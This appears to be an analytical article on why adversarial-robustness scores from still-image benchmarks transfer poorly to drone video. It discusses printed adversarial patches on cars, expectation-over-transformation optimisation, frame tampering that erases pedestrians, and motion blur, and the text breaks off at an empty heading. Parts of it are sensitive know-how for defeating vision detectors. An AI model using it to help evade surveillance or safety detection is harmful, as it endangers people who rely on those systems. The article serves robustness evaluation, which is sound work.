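# Why adversarial robustness measured on still images does not reliably carry over to live drone video

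## What still-image robustness tests measure, and how a drone sees

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to stay accurate when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. In computer vision, researchers have measured it mostly on still photographs. The two best-known collections are ImageNet, which gives each picture one of a thousand labels, and COCO, which contains everyday scenes with a box and a label for every object from eighty categories. A drone runs the same families of models, but its camera moves, its video may be compressed and sent by radio, and a small computer has to produce results while the drone is flying. Whether a score from still photographs carries over to these conditions depends first on what the score measures.

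The models perform three tasks. A classifier gives one label to a whole image. A detector finds each object in the image, draws a box around it and attaches a label and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so that a car keeps one identity while it stays in view. Classification is easy to score because the label is either right or wrong. For detection, testers compare each predicted box with the true one by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They accept the box if the IoU passes a threshold such as 0.5. Average precision (AP) combines missed objects, false alarms and box accuracy into one number per class, and mAP is the mean of AP over the classes.

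An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. The change is often too small for a person to see. The perturbation budget is the most an attacker may change the input. The usual ImageNet budget is 4/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

### Robust accuracy and how benchmarks estimate it

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. For $N$ images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, a model $f$ and a budget $\varepsilon$,

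$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big],$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is its largest change to any single value, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A single successful $\delta$ is enough to lose the image.

Nobody can compute that minimum by trying every possible $\delta$. A standard ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 colour values, and each could take nine settings in whole steps. Testers therefore run an attack, a search for a damaging $\delta$, and count the images still classified correctly. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) defines robust accuracy as accuracy on adversarial examples that an attack generates from the original data, and clean accuracy as accuracy on the originals.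 Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true value, because a better search can only lower it. The gap can exceed four percentage points. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a ResNet-101 classifier that kept 46.5% accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack and 42.2% under a stronger suite, on the same 1,000 images and with the same budget.

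The stronger suite is AutoAttack, which combines four attack methods and needs no tuning for each model. Some methods use the model's internals, and others use only its outputs. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run AutoAttack on submitted models and publish a leaderboard; for ImageNet they use 5,000 validation images at 4/255. They accept only defences that have usable gradients, always return the same output for the same input, and contain no optimisation loop. They argue that defences that break these rules often make the attack harder to run without making the model much more robust. They also invite adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, wherever AutoAttack may have overestimated a model's robustness.

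A drone's whole imaging chain would not qualify under those rules, because sensor noise differs from one frame to the next and a video codec rounds values off, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. So a RobustBench score applies only to the network, which takes a finished array of pixels as input.

In the table that Croce and colleagues distribute with their models, the top ImageNet entry is a large transformer, Swin-L, trained with *MIMIR* (2023), which pre-trains the network on partly masked images. It classifies 78.62% of the clean images correctly and 59.68% of the attacked ones. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training gets 76.52% and 0.00%. The runner-up, another Swin-L, trails the leader by 0.12 points, or six images out of 5,000. The online leaderboard includes a few models that the table lacks, so the best known score may be higher than 59.68%. The newest ImageNet entries in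 the table date from 2024.

Differences of a point or two between models deserve little weight. Reznik and colleagues measured 62.3% robust accuracy for the same RobustBench runner-up, compared with 59.56% on the leaderboard, using the same budget and attack suite. The most likely reason for the gap is the sample of images, since the standard error with 1,000 images is about 1.5 points.

Most of the models in the table owe their robustness to adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples at every training step and trains the model on them. This training also lowers accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared each of the 30 robust ImageNet models in RobustBench, whose mean robust accuracy is 46.69%, with an ordinary model of the same architecture. The robust models were on average 8.52 percentage points less accurate on clean images. This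 loss probably matters more for a drone than for a benchmark, since nearly every frame a drone processes will come from a flight that nobody is attacking.

Robust accuracy also describes only how a model behaves within a small distance of ordinary photographs, and a model that is stable there can behave oddly on other images. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier, tested on the pictures made to set it against another, predicted an individual's choice about as well as a coin toss (48.6 to 51.3%, depending on the model). The majority view of the other participants predicted it 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. Because these images were built to expose disagreement, the percentages don't measure how often a classifier goes wrong in normal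 use. They are still evidence against assuming that a model with high robust accuracy judges images well in general, and frames from 60 metres up differ from the photographs in ImageNet.

Detection has no exact equivalent of the surviving share. AP is calculated by ranking all the detections in a dataset by confidence, so no single image passes or fails. Testers working with COCO instead report mAP on the clean and attacked images and use the drop to measure the damage. An attack that makes a detector miss parked cars and one that makes it report cars that aren't there might lower mAP by the same number of points, but they would affect a drone looking for somewhere to land very differently.

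### Attack tests and corruption tests

Common corruptions are natural degradations, such as blur, noise or fog, that nobody has optimised against the model. The standard test for them, ImageNet-C, applies computer-generated noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity and averages the accuracy. An attack test instead searches for the worst case within a set limit on how much the image can change.

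Adversarial corruption differs from random corruption in how its settings are chosen, not in how it looks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) rendered fog and snow with random settings and then with settings optimised to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong label. The random versions hardly affected the classifiers. The optimised versions produced confident errors, even though the optimised snowfall was lighter than the random snowfall.

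A model that resists worst-case perturbations does not necessarily cope better with average ones. On RobustBench, an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 keeps 38.14% accuracy under attack at 4/255, while an ordinary ResNet-50 falls to zero. On the common corruptions in ImageNet-C, however, the ordinary network scores higher, with 39.48% against 36.09%. The two architectures differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, though the wider network would normally have the advantage.

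Croce and colleagues give a starker case from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. On 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, an ordinary model scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained models scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. They also report that adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10 on average across all the corruptions. Which model is better therefore depends on the type of corruption, and a drone operator would need to know whether the aircraft will meet fog or sensor noise.

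A model's resistance to one kind of attack is a poor guide to its resistance to others. Kang and colleagues trained 48 models against eight attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They scored each model on a scale where 100 means roughly "as accurate as the best model trained against this very attack". Raising the per-pixel budget during training from 4 to 16 lifted the score on the per-pixel attack from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score on six attacks that the models had not trained against fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Ordinary training scored 7.3 on the per-pixel attack and averaged 14.0 on the other six, so adversarial training still helped against unfamiliar attacks, but much less than the per-pixel score would suggest. The experiment is old and the models are small by present standards, so the exact values call for caution.

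RobustBench has since added a second corruption set, ImageNet-3DCC, which is closer to what a drone camera produces. Its twelve corruptions include motion blur, low light, bit errors and H.265 video compression artefacts. RobustBench still scores each image separately, with no frames before or after it.

### From the scene to the flight controller

A drone's picture starts with the scene, which includes the ground, the objects on it, sunlight, haze, and anything an attacker has put there. The lens projects the scene onto the sensor. Each point on the sensor adds up the light that reaches it during the exposure, so anything that moves relative to the camera in that time blurs. Many small cameras read the sensor row by row, so the top and bottom of a single frame record slightly different moments. An image processor then fills in the colours, reduces noise, sharpens the image, and adjusts brightness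 and white balance, usually changing its settings as the light changes.

The photographs in ImageNet and COCO went through these stages too, but most were taken by people who pointed the camera at a subject and kept the pictures that came out well. The standard test applies the attack only afterwards, to the finished pixels.

The next steps depend on where the detector runs. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual hardware of a small drone: an onboard computer that processes sensor data and governs the flight logic, a flight controller that keeps the aircraft stable and on its planned path, and a radio link, typically at 2.4 or 5.8 GHz, with cellular networks as an option for longer distances. If the detector runs on board, it can read frames straight from the image processor. If it runs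 on the ground, the drone first compresses the video, storing most frames as differences from their neighbours and discarding fine detail, and then sends it over a link that may lose some of the data.

On either route, the frame is usually too large for the detector, so software resizes it. *A Review of Vision-based Vehicle Detection for UAV-based Traffic Monitoring* (Ye and Kyrkou, 2026) describes the next stages. The first block of the network extracts features from the image, the second merges features of different scales so that small objects are not lost, and the third outputs boxes and classes. A tracking module then assigns each vehicle an identity and links its detections into a path. The review also describes the main alternative to shrinking the frame, which is to cut it into overlapping tiles and run the detector on each. Tiling can raise AP by up to 14.5% on aerial datasets such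 as VisDrone, a collection of drone images, but more tiles require more computation. Delay is also a drawback, which streaming accuracy measures by scoring each answer against the world at the moment the answer is available.

The flight controller is the last stage. It acts on positions from the tracker, received either directly or through planning software, and by moving the aircraft it changes what the camera sees next. An ImageNet test does not cover this stage because it scores only the predicted label. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri stress in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that the output of perception in such systems goes directly into planning and control, with little or no human oversight, so an early error can grow as it passes through later stages.

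One example flight makes the sizes concrete. A drone flies at 15 m/s, 60 m above the ground, with its camera pointing straight down. The focal length is 3,000 pixels, the exposure 1/100 s, and the frame is 3,840 pixels wide. The width of ground that one pixel covers, called the ground sample distance, is the height divided by the focal length:

$$\frac{60\ \text{m}}{3{,}000\ \text{pixels}} = 0.02\ \text{m per pixel}.$$

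The frame covers a strip of ground 76.8 m wide, and a parked car 4.5 m long spans 225 pixels. But the detector takes an input 640 pixels wide, so resizing shrinks the frame by a factor of six. Each pixel then covers 12 cm, and the car is 37.5 pixels long.

If the car is about 1.8 m wide, it covers about 560 pixels of the detector's input. COCO's scoring rules class anything under 1,024 pixels (32 by 32) as a small object. A classifier in an ImageNet test receives 50,176 pixels, and its subject usually fills a good part of them. Cutting the frame into tiles 640 pixels wide would keep the car at its full length of 225 pixels, but the detector would have to run at least six times for every strip across the frame.

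### Four things that might carry over

Whether a robustness result transfers to a drone is at least four separate questions. One is whether the score carries over, so that a model with 60% robust accuracy on photographs also gets 60% in the air. There is little reason to expect this, given how much else changes. Another is whether the ranking carries over, which is a weaker requirement. If model A beats model B on ImageNet and would also beat it on the drone, a buyer can use the leaderboard to choose between them even though its scores are wrong for the drone. The reversal between attack accuracy and ImageNet-C shows that a ranking can change even between still-image tests.

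An attack's effect may not carry over either. A perturbation that defeats a detector on a stored image could fail or keep working after passing through a lens, a codec and a resizer. The benefit of a defence, meaning the gain over the same system without it, can also shrink. Kang and colleagues' models gained a lot against the attack used in training but only modestly against the others. Some of these four things can carry over while others do not. For example, a defence might keep its whole benefit, say ten points, while the scores with and without it both fall sharply.

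A static test can make a system look either less safe or safer than it is. It can understate safety because the standard attack sets the exact pixel values the network reads, which an outsider who can only place something in the scene cannot do. In the example flight, a resizer that averages blends 36 camera pixels into each pixel the detector receives, and this may erase a fine pattern. The test can overstate safety because it uses clean photographs with large subjects, gives the attacker one image where a video offers thousands, and checks only for a wrong label, not for any effect on the aircraft's steering. Several of these factors act at once on a real drone, in opposite directions, so argument alone cannot establish their net effect.

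Few measurements show whether still-image robustness carries over to live drone video. In a January 2026 survey, Sharifi and colleagues conclude that most defences against falsified visual input have been validated on static datasets, such as ImageNet and COCO, and in controlled laboratory conditions, which limits how far the results generalise to real-time attacks. They write that few of the techniques have run on actual small-drone hardware, where vibration blurs the image, power is limited and results must reach the flight controller on time. They also find no standard adversarial benchmark for small drones.

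This is a judgement from reading the literature. Sharifi and colleagues ran no experiment to support it and give no count for "most". Lopez Pellicer and colleagues give a related count. Of the 115 defence papers in their review, 82 came from general computer vision and 33 from work on autonomous systems. This is consistent with the judgement, but the proportion partly reflects what they set out to collect, and a paper about autonomous systems may also use still images. Both reviews are evidence about where researchers have tested, but they don't measure how far the results would change in flight. Measuring that would require testing the same models, attacks and defences once on still images and once on a flying drone.

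## What an attacker can change: pixels, printed patterns and the video stream

The standard ImageNet attack directly changes the pixel values a network reads, but someone trying to mislead a drone can rarely do that. They can put something in the scene, interfere with the camera, or break into the video system and alter frames after capture. An attack introduced earlier has to remain effective through more of the imaging chain.

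### Where an attack enters

A printed pattern placed in the scene changes at every stage between the printer and the model. The printer reproduces only some colours, sunlight and haze shift those colours, blur and compression reduce contrast, and resizing averages the detail that remains. The camera also records the pattern from a slightly different position in every frame. However, the attacker needs no access to the aircraft, and a single print can affect every frame in which it appears.

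A printed sheet can turn a pixel from black to white, a change of 255 levels, but it has no effect on the pixels around it. The limits on the attacker are the size of the sheet, the printer's colours and the places where someone can lay the sheet, so testers have to state the budget in physical units instead of per pixel. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), for example, Du, Chen and colleagues put an A0 sheet (1,189 by 841 mm) on the roofs of cars. On the example flight at 60 m, that sheet would cover about ten by seven pixels of the detector's input.

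An attacker can also interfere with the sensor directly, without printing anything. For a camera, the simplest way is to aim a bright light at the lens. Automatic exposure may reduce the glare after a few frames, but it also darkens the rest of the picture, and the video is still compressed and resized afterwards. A budget of 4/255 describes this attack poorly too, because strong light can push a large part of the frame to the maximum value. Better measures would be the power of the light, its distance and how long the attacker can keep it aimed at a moving aircraft.

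There is little evidence about sensor interference on drones. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, treats spoofing and jamming as general threats to sensors. Of the 29 entries in its table of attacks on visual perception, 15 are digital and 14 are physical. Only two list a drone dataset, and both are digital attacks on trackers.

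When an attacker alters frames after capture, the weather, lens and sensor don't affect the alteration. Compression still weakens a change made before the video encoder, but a change made after decoding passes only through the resizer before reaching the network. A per-pixel budget makes most sense at this stage because the attacker sets pixel values directly and small changes are hard for a person watching the video to notice, although the attacker is free to exceed it.

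This route requires far more access. Du and colleagues point out that digital attacks presume full access to the images, and they see these attacks as mainly useful for producing adversarial training examples. An intruder who can rewrite frames on the onboard computer may also be able to change the detector's output or the commands to the flight controller, in which case the network's robust accuracy hardly matters.

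An attacker also has little time to compute a perturbation for live video. A tester can spend minutes on one ImageNet photograph because it doesn't change. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, and a perturbation computed for the previous frame no longer lines up with the objects in the new one. To keep up, the 100-step gradient attack that Reznik and colleagues ran on still images would have to finish each step in a third of a millisecond. An attacker could instead prepare one perturbation that works on many images, but would still have to write it into every frame.

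An outsider without access to the video mostly cannot carry out the per-image attack behind a RobustBench score, so a low score overstates the danger from that person. The danger is greater if the outsider can print a pattern that works from many positions, and researchers argued in 2017 about whether that was possible.

### The 2017 dispute over moving cameras

The argument began with self-driving cars. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made adversarial versions of stop-sign photographs using three standard methods. They deliberately set a high perturbation budget of 51/255, nearly thirteen times the usual one for ImageNet. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-sized sign from a few metres away.

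At 0.5 m, the YOLO detector found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 m, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones. The extra metre removed almost all of the attack's effect, but the detector already missed 72% of the clean signs at that distance, which left few detections for the attack to prevent.

Lu and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign classifier, and one set of patterns became more effective with distance. The recognition rate for altered signs was 70% of the rate for clean ones at 0.5 m and 23% at 1.5 m. They attribute this to the coarser patterns this attack produced, which remained visible from further away. A pattern seems to work best over some range of distances, which need not be the closest.

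They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They argued that a car could therefore protect itself by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. They also acknowledged that much of their attack on the detector targeted outputs unrelated to the stop sign, so the attack may have been weaker than it could have been.

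Nicolas Papernot, an adversarial-examples researcher at Pennsylvania State University, suggested in Quartz's *Instead of hacking self driving cars researchers are trying to hack* that a more sophisticated attacker would design the pattern for different angles. Five days after the stop-sign paper appeared, OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) presented images that fooled a classifier across a range of scales and perspectives, including a printed picture of a kitten.

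The same post confirmed part of what Lu's group had found. Enlarging an ordinary adversarial picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002 defeated the attack. When a drone camera points straight down from 60 m, the image grows by the same factor if the drone descends 12 cm.

### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method behind the reply, which they call expectation over transformation. They agree that standard adversarial examples don't consistently fool classifiers in the physical world, and name viewpoint shifts and camera noise among the reasons. Their remedy is to include those changes in the search. For a pattern $P$ placed in a scene $x$, the objective is

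$$P^{*}=\arg\max_{P\in\mathcal{B}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(t(x,P)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of patterns within the attacker's budget, $t$ is one set of viewing conditions, such as a particular distance, angle and brightness, and $t(x,P)$ is the resulting image. The model is $f$, the correct answer is $y$, and the loss $L$ is large when the model is wrong. $T$ is the distribution of viewing conditions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The ordinary attack on a still image is the special case in which $T$ contains a single view.

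Software cannot average over infinitely many views, so it samples them. The implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) averages the model's predictions and gradients over a chosen number of random transformations. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Athalye's group used rescaling, rotation and random noise for flat images, and changes of pose for 3D-printed objects.

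The formula optimises an average, so the pattern can still fail under some of the conditions in $T$. For example, a pattern that succeeds in 90% of views spread evenly between 10 and 30 m could work everywhere up to 28 m and fail completely beyond that. The result gives no assurance outside $T$. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes the method as making adversarial examples robust to dynamic physical conditions, but this holds at most for the conditions the attacker simulated.

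If $T$ leaves out something that happens on every flight, such as video compression, a patch may fail in the air because the tester prepared it badly. The drone would look safer than it is, since a real attacker could account for the missing condition. A report of a patch test therefore needs to include both $T$ and the size of the patch.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) widened the range of conditions that a stop-sign pattern is designed to withstand, adding changes in perspective, size and position. Many detectors divide the image into cells and use different network weights for each, so a pattern has to work in several cells as the sign moves across the frame. A Robohub post by researchers, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, describes a video test in which YOLO missed a real stop sign with stickers on it in almost every frame.

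Three members of the original group reached a similar result before the end of the year. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) built physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a slower detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, but they needed large perturbations. The group's earlier measurements still hold for patterns computed without regard to viewpoint, but majority voting across frames can't protect a car or a drone from a pattern that fools the detector in most of them.

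### Patches made for drone images

Drones see objects from above at many angles and distances, whereas a car approaches a stop sign from the front along a predictable path. In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023) designed patches for drone views. They varied brightness, contrast, noise and printed colour during optimisation, rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, and scaled it to 30% of each object's bounding box.

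They tested the patches on VisDrone images with two versions of the YOLOv5 detector, a small one for aircraft with little computing power and a large one. For the small detector with COCO pre-training, the optimised patch lowered mAP over cars, trucks, buses and people from 0.66 to 0.11. A patch of random noise lowered it to 0.40, so nearly half of the loss came from covering part of each object with any pattern. For trucks, random noise lowered AP from 0.46 to 0.14 and the optimised patch lowered it to 0.03, so covering accounted for about three quarters of the loss.

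When the patch was enlarged from 20% to 30% of the box, the detector missed 78% of the cars it had previously detected, up from 41%. A patch made for the small detector also hid 69% or 79% of the cars from the large detector, depending on how the large one had been trained. Both are versions of YOLOv5, so these results are weak evidence of how the patch would perform against an unrelated design.

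Although the photographs were taken by drones, this is still a still-image test, because Shrestha and colleagues pasted the patches into stored pictures and left physical trials to future work. They also removed objects covering less than 0.05% of the image, which is about 205 pixels, or 14 by 14, at their input size of 640 by 640. This excluded the distant objects on which a patch would have the fewest pixels. The range of rotations was also narrow, whereas a drone circling a parked car would see a patch on the car's roof at every angle.

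### From pasted patches to printed ones

The closest comparison between pasted and printed patches in aerial images comes from two papers that share one physical experiment. Woo and Lee (2026) ran new digital tests for *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* and presented them alongside physical results, for which their table cites Du and colleagues. The physical values and frame totals exactly match those in Du and colleagues' earlier paper, so Woo and Lee did not repeat the physical experiment.

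The detector in both papers is YOLOv3, pre-trained on COCO and then trained on overhead pictures of cars. It gives each candidate box an objectness score, which is its confidence that the box contains an object. For the digital tests, Woo and Lee report mAP and the average percentage by which a patch reduces the objectness score. They tried a sheet on the roof, three strips around the car, and two strips along its sides, and tested a random pattern in each layout as a control. The table gives their results for a street scene, using patches optimised for changes in geometry and colour.

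| Patch position | Pattern | mAP (%) | Objectness reduction (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No patch | None | 56.22 | – |
| Roof | Random | 20.01 | 29.06 |
| Roof | Optimised | 5.98 | 72.59 |
| Around the car | Random | 27.28 | 20.65 |
| Around the car | Optimised | 7.46 | 85.51 |
| Both sides | Random | 39.65 | 15.66 |
| Both sides | Optimised | 10.85 | 67.43 |

Woo and Lee conclude that strips around the car are the most effective digital attack. The strips reduce objectness by 85.51%, compared with 72.59% for the roof sheet, but the roof sheet reduces mAP slightly more. At the dimensions given for printing, the three strips have a combined area of 1.92 square metres and the roof sheet has an area of 1.00, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

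The control, a random pattern on the car's roof, cut mAP from 56.22% to 20.01%, a loss of 36 points. Optimising the pattern cut it by another 14 points. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns. That fits the objectness figures, but for the roof sheet, the random pattern alone caused 72% of the mAP loss. This detector may do badly on any car with an unfamiliar pattern on its roof, which would be a reliability problem even without an attack.

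Whether training a patch with simulated weather helps the attacker also depends on the measure. When the optimisation included simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in light, the roof patch reduced objectness by 53.76%, compared with 72.59% without them, and the researchers judge such training unhelpful to the attacker. But the patch trained with weather lowered mAP further, to 4.10% instead of 5.98%. Simulated weather without a patch lowered mAP to 34.15%.

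The attack's effect also depended on how strongly the optimisation favoured smooth patterns. The strips around the car, trained with simulated weather, reduced objectness by 33.18% with no smoothing, about 80% with moderate smoothing and 47.19% with the heaviest.

For the physical test, Du and colleagues printed patches and used three of their own cars (grey, white and blue). They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at about 60 m. The street footage has 5,225 frames, 4,699 of them with patches, and the drone footage has 2,126 frames, 1,084 of them with patches. At the stated 25 frames per second, the patched part of the drone footage lasts about 43 seconds.

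The attacker had large advantages. Du and colleagues assumed complete knowledge of the detector and optimised each patch on several hundred photographs of the same street or car park. They measured the result as a ratio, dividing a car's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without it:

$$\text{objectness ratio}=\frac{\text{mean score in frames with the patch}}{\text{mean score in frames without it}}.$$

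A ratio of 1 means that the patch did nothing, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

In the street, the roof sheet did better than the strips. With the cars parked in sunlight, the ratios for the grey car were 0.251 with the roof sheet and 0.429 with the strips, and for the white car 0.285 and 0.748. A tester choosing between the two layouts by digital objectness would have wrongly picked the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, and that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb this position, while the sheet moves with the car. This is plausible, but no experiment tested it.

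The evidence for the reversal is footage of two cars, filmed from a building in one kind of light. Du and colleagues didn't test the strips in the car park because the cars stood too close together, so the only drone footage can't show which layout works better.

In that footage, the effect of a single layout varied widely between cars. With the roof sheet, the ratio was 0.208 for the blue car, 0.509 for the grey one and 0.746 for the white one. The blue car was in shade and the other two were in sun, so the comparison mixes the effects of colour and lighting. The blue car's score was also visibly lower without a patch. Du and colleagues show unpatched cars in the car park with scores above 0.9. If the white car's unpatched score was about 0.9, a ratio of 0.746 would leave its average score near 0.67, still above their detection threshold of 0.5.

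The digital results for the same two places give a rough estimate of how much of the attack's effect carried over to the printed patches. In the street, the pasted roof patch reduced objectness by 71% and the printed one by 66 to 80%, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. In the car park, the pasted patch reduced it by 88% and the printed one by 25 to 79%. The digital test predicted the street result well but overstated the effect of the attack in the drone footage. This is only an indication, because the calculations differ slightly between the two settings and very few cars were tested.

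Du and colleagues didn't print a random pattern for each car, which would have shown how much of the physical effect came from optimisation and how much from placing a large sheet of paper on a car. The physical ratios alone can't separate the two, because random patterns also had a large effect in the digital tests.

### Tampering with the video stream

In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) tested a digital attack that doesn't limit how much each pixel can change. Their software finds pedestrians in a frame and covers them with background from an earlier frame, so the detector receives a plausible image of an empty crossing. The attacker needs access to the roadside computer or to the video before it reaches the detector, but doesn't need to know how the detector works.

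The footage came from cameras at an intersection in South Carolina. With the YOLO26 detector, the attack removed 97.59% of pedestrian detections at 1280 by 720 pixels and 91.21% at 1920 by 1080. With Faster R-CNN, the reduction was about 87%. Hasan and colleagues attribute the weaker YOLO26 result at the higher resolution partly to pedestrians who stayed in the picture because the software had no clean background to copy over them. Three existing tools for spotting manipulated images did about as well as chance.

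A per-pixel budget does not measure whether an attack has erased the pedestrians from a frame. The decibel figures that Hasan and colleagues give for YOLO convert to a typical change of about 42 levels inside the replaced regions but only 2.5 levels over the whole frame. That whole-frame average is below the usual ImageNet budget of 4, although the budget limits the largest change to any value. Adversarial training against small perturbations gives no protection here, because the altered image contains nobody, so detecting no one is the correct output.

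Processing took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, or roughly 6 to 14 frames per second. Hasan and colleagues call this near real time, but it would be two to five times too slow for video at 30 frames per second. The computer on a small drone would be slower still, though an attacker who intercepts video on its way to a ground station could use a larger machine. The test used 191 stored frames, sampled two seconds apart, so it didn't examine whether the altered video looks continuous.

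These results are hard to apply to drones mainly because the cameras were fixed at the roadside. The method copies background from the same pixel coordinates in an earlier frame, which works only if the viewpoint has barely changed. On the example flight, the drone moves half a metre between frames at 30 frames per second, which shifts the ground by 25 pixels in the full-resolution image. After two seconds the shift is 1,500 pixels. The software would have to align the frames first, which takes extra time and leaves errors around tall objects. A hovering drone is closer to the test conditions, but wind and vibration still move its camera.

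## Motion blur, sensor readout and video compression

A drone's movement blurs its video even when nobody interferes with the stream, because the ground moves past the camera during each exposure. Tests on stored photographs mostly leave out this blur, and the omission affects the results for both the attack and the detector.

### How long the blur is

Take a camera that points straight down from height $h$ and has a focal length of $f$ pixels. A point on the ground $X$ metres from the spot directly below the camera appears $fX/h$ pixels from the centre of the image. If the drone flies at speed $v$, the point crosses the image at $fv/h$ pixels per second. During an exposure of $t$ seconds it leaves a streak of length

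$$L = f\,t\,\frac{v}{h}.$$

For the example flight, $L$ is 3,000 × 0.01 × 15/60, or 7.5 pixels. The drone travels 15 cm during the exposure and each pixel covers 2 cm of ground, which also gives 7.5 pixels.

Rotation adds to this. If the camera tilts at $\omega$ radians per second, the middle of the image shifts by $f\omega$ pixels per second, whatever the height. When the tilt and the flight shift the image in the same direction, the blur is

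$$L = f\,t\left(\frac{v}{h}+\omega\right),$$

and when they act in opposite directions they partly cancel. A tilt of 30 degrees per second would alone give about 16 pixels, twice the blur from flying forwards. Rotation about the camera's own axis leaves the centre of the image sharp and blurs the edges, by about 10 pixels at the sides of the example frame for the same rate of turn. A gimbal, which is a motorised mount that steadies the camera, removes most of the blur from rotation but none of the blur from forward flight.

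Blur depends heavily on exposure time. In bright sun a camera can expose for 1/1000 s, which cuts the blur on the example flight to 0.75 pixels. The same aircraft on the same route may therefore produce sharp video at noon and blurred video at dusk. Readers can't work out the blur from a test report that gives the speed and height but not the exposure time.

### Why fine patterns suffer most

Suppose a printed patch has stripes across the direction of flight, with brightness that rises and falls as a wave of period $p$ pixels. Each sensor pixel records the average of that wave over a length $L$:

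$$\frac{1}{L}\int_{-L/2}^{L/2}\cos\frac{2\pi(x+s)}{p}\,ds=\frac{\sin(\pi L/p)}{\pi L/p}\,\cos\frac{2\pi x}{p}.$$

Uniform blur leaves the stripes where they were but multiplies their contrast by $|\sin(\pi L/p)/(\pi L/p)|$. The table gives this factor for three patterns and three amounts of blur.

| Period in camera pixels | Period on the ground | Example flight, 1/100 s (7.5 px) | Tilt of 30°/s alone, 1/100 s (15.7 px) | Example flight, 1/1000 s (0.75 px) |
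|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 80 cm | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 20 cm | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4 cm | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

On the example flight, motion blur leaves a coarse pattern almost intact and nearly erases a fine one. The A0 sheet that Du and colleagues put on car roofs would be 59 camera pixels long, with room for only one and a half of the 80 cm waves. Stripes parallel to the flight path keep their full contrast, so the same patch could work when the drone approaches from the north and fail when it approaches from the east.

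Blur and resizing remove much of the same detail, so their effects don't simply add up. When software shrinks the example frame to 640 pixels, the finest pattern that the detector's input can hold has a period of 12 camera pixels. Blur leaves 47% of that pattern's contrast, and resizing would remove anything finer even without blur. If the detector processes the frame in full-resolution tiles, it could in principle use much finer patterns, so blur then removes detail that the detector could otherwise have used.

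A digital perturbation added after capture is not blurred. Motion blur affects a printed patch $P$ along with the scene $x$, so the detector receives $b(x+P)$, where $b$ is the blur. With a digital perturbation $\delta$, the detector receives $b(x)+\delta$, so $\delta$ keeps its full strength. The digital perturbation may even do more damage than on a sharp photograph if the detector is already less certain about the blurred objects.

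The objects also blur. A 7.5-pixel streak is about 3% of the length of the 225-pixel car, but 30% of the width of a person seen from above, who is roughly 25 pixels across. Tests on sharp photographs therefore tend to overstate both how dangerous a printed patch would be in flight and how accurate the detector would be with no attacker present.

### Patches tested under blur

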